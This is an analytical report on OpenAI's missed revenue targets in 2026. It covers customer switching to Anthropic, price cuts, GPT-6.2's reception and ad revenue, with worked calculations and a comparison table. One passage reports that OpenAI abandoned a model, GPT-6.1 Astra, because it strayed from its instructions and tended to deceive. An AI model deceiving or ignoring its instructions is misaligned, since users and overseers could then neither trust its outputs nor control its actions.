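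Spending data also suggest that customers moved. Freedom Bunker describes a Journal chart, based on OpenRouter data, showing how businesses split their spending between OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI's share rose from about 20 percent in January to nearly 60 percent in the weeks after GPT-6 came out, then fell to the mid-30s. The rise alone does not prove that Anthropic lost revenue, because total spending may also have grown.

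Ramp's data are more direct evidence. Businesses' spending on Anthropic's tokens fell 13 percent in September, while their total token spending was nearly flat. Some businesses had probably moved work from Claude to GPT-6, although Anthropic's price cuts may explain part of the fall. Ramp Economics Lab described businesses' contracts with the two companies as "not particularly restrictive", so customers could switch quickly.

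This makes the Journal's April explanation more plausible for business sales. If customers could leave Claude for GPT-6 within weeks, others could have chosen Claude Code over OpenAI's products the previous winter, even though studies of OpenRouter in 2025 had found little switching between companies. OpenAI's own products were also part of the cause, since the company won sales back by improving its models and charging less, which it could in principle have done earlier.

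### The December report

On 3 December the Journal reported that OpenAI was falling behind its internal targets for the fourth quarter. Its annualized revenue was $50 billion at the end of November, about the same as two months earlier. One of the Journal's sources said this was nearly 20 percent below the company's outlook for the quarter, according to the text in the Hindustan Times. Consumers and businesses had both increased their spending less than OpenAI expected.

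The Journal did not give the target itself, but one can work it out:

$50 billion / (1 − 0.20) = $62.5 billion

Since the shortfall was "nearly" 20 percent, the target was probably about $62 billion. NDTV Profit treats this as the year-end target, but in October OpenAI had told investors to expect at least $70 billion by then. It would be odd for a company to tell investors to expect about $8 billion more than its own target.

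The two figures are consistent if $62 billion was the target for November. Growing from $50 billion to $70 billion in three months at a constant percentage rate would require OpenAI to reach $62.6 billion after two months. On that reading, it was on course to miss its year-end forecast of $70 billion by much more than 20 percent. If it ended the year at $50 billion, it would be 29 percent short.

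A gap of $12 billion in annualized revenue equals $1 billion a month. If OpenAI had followed the path to $70 billion, its sales for the quarter would have been about $15 billion; with no growth, they would have been about $12.5 billion.

Even so, OpenAI would beat its original target for 2026. It made $22.4 billion in the first three quarters, so another $12.5 billion would bring the year to about $35 billion. According to Freedom Bunker, OpenAI had told investors to expect roughly $30 billion. The company missed in December because it had raised its expectations after the strong summer.

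### Causes of the autumn stall

The Journal's sources mainly blamed the lackluster debut of GPT-6.2. One early tester "genuinely hated" parts of it and preferred Anthropic's Opus 5.5 for coding, but praised its ability to operate a computer (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*). If customers reacted the same way, the poor reception would have cost OpenAI more revenue because those customers had a good alternative.

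However, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 only in November, so the model's reception can't explain why revenue didn't grow in October.

OpenAI made two decisions at the end of September that fit the timing better. It abandoned GPT-6.1 Astra, which too often strayed from its instructions and tended to deceive, so it had no new top model in the following weeks. It also launched GPT-6.1 Sol, which was almost as capable at a fifth of the price. A customer who switched to Sol would pay 80 percent less for the same work, so OpenAI would need that customer to use Sol for five times as much work to keep its revenue steady.

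Falling prices affected the whole market. The average price Ramp's customers paid per token fell 21 percent in a month, while their spending on AI rose 1.65 percent in October. Those figures imply they used about 29 percent more tokens (1.0165 / 0.79 = 1.29) for almost the same money. Kharazian also found that 1 percent of businesses accounted for 80 percent of OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue from Ramp's customers, so growth could slow if a few companies spent less.

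Freedom Bunker estimates from Ramp's charts that spending on OpenAI's tokens fell by roughly half in the ten weeks after its September peak. That is hard to reconcile with Kharazian's finding that it rose 2.1 percent in October. If both are right, nearly all of the drop must have come in November. OpenAI's total revenue could then have stayed flat only if revenue from subscriptions or ads grew enough to replace the lost token sales.

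Among OpenAI's rivals, Forlini mentions Google's Neon model, which was gaining share on OpenRouter, and Amazon's Ergo. Neon came out in late November and Ergo in December, so neither could have contributed to the stall in October.

Anthropic led among businesses. In the week to 15 November, it received 58.7 percent of token spending on Ramp and OpenAI received 37.2 percent, according to *Anthropic Aktie* (2026). But Anthropic had also been ahead in the third quarter, when OpenAI was growing quickly, and in October spending on Anthropic's tokens rose only 0.5 percent, less than spending on OpenAI's. SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, was growing faster. It gained 2.2 percentage points in a month, but only 6.3 percent of Ramp's businesses paid for its services.

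Investors also lowered their expectations for Anthropic. Sources had told Reuters that its annualized revenue would reach $100 billion by the end of the year, but forecasts had fallen to about $74 billion by November, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Narrows Revenue Gap With OpenAI Ahead of Its IPO* (2026). If Anthropic had been winning the sales that OpenAI expected, forecasts of Anthropic's revenue should have held up better.

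Competition could still have hurt both companies through prices. Jin reported that OpenAI cut prices, and Anthropic lowered some of its prices too. Customers could then do more work with AI without paying either company more. This would explain the business slowdown better than the consumer slowdown, because subscription prices did not fall in the same way.

### OpenAI's reply and its advertising

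OpenAI did not dispute the Journal's figures in its published reply. A spokesperson said that "our enterprise revenue run rate doubled in Q3", that advertising was growing rapidly and that cybersecurity offered new opportunities, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI misses revenue target, triggering global AI stock selloff*. That enterprise growth came before the stall in October and November, so it doesn't explain the stall.

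Advertising had reached $3 billion in annualized revenue, or 6 percent of the total. OpenAI was selling ads to more companies and showing more of them to users. The Next Web reported that the share of American ChatGPT conversations with an ad rose from 14 percent in May to 26 percent in June. If ad revenue was still rising in the autumn while the total stayed flat, OpenAI's other revenue must have fallen slightly.

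Ad revenue was probably behind plan. OpenAI had forecast $2.5 billion for 2026. At a rate of $3 billion a year, earning that much takes ten months, so ads would have had to reach that rate by the beginning of March, when the rate was about $100 million a year.

Under a plan with equal monthly increases from February, annualized ad revenue would have reached about $4.5 billion in November. If OpenAI's fourth-quarter outlook still assumed that amount, ads accounted for $1.5 billion of the $12 billion gap, or about an eighth. Rivals had little to do with that part, since ChatGPT's ad sales could grow more slowly than planned even if it lost no users to Claude or Gemini.

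### How the two shortfalls compare

| | Reported in April | Reported in December |
|---|---|---|
| What OpenAI missed | A goal for weekly users, ChatGPT's 2025 revenue target and several monthly revenue targets | Its outlook for annualized revenue in the fourth quarter |
| Size | About 14% for users; not given for revenue | Nearly 20% |
| Main cause given | Anthropic for the monthly targets, Gemini for the 2025 target | The reception of GPT-6.2 |
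| Anthropic's growth at the time | Annualized revenue more than tripled in just over three months | Spending on its tokens almost flat on Ramp |
| OpenAI's reply | Called the report "clickbait" | Pointed to enterprise growth and ads |

The December shortfall was probably much larger in dollars than the earlier one. By the end of November, OpenAI was earning about $1 billion a month less than planned, ten times what a 5 percent miss would have cost it in March.

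The second shortfall was also easier to measure, because the Journal reported both a result and a percentage. Friar had confirmed in a November interview that annualized revenue was close to $50 billion at the end of September. The November figure and the target still depend on unnamed sources, and one person provided the percentage. "Flat" is also approximate, since an increase from $48 billion in September to $50 billion in November would be growth of 4 percent.

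Annualized revenue is partly a projection, so it is a less certain measure than monthly sales, for which OpenAI missed its targets in the spring. OpenAI declined to tell Fortune how it calculates the annualized figure. A price cut near the end of November would lower the full-year projection, even if customers later responded by using more.

The Journal's sources blamed a rival for the monthly misses in the spring and OpenAI's own model for those in the autumn. The two explanations may overlap, since businesses in the spring were choosing Claude Code over products that OpenAI had yet to improve, and in November a tester who disliked GPT-6.2 recommended Claude instead. But Anthropic was growing faster in the spring, when it was adding far more revenue than OpenAI was missing, so even a small share of those sales could have closed the gap. In October, spending on Claude was almost flat, so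 OpenAI had few new sales to lose to Anthropic.
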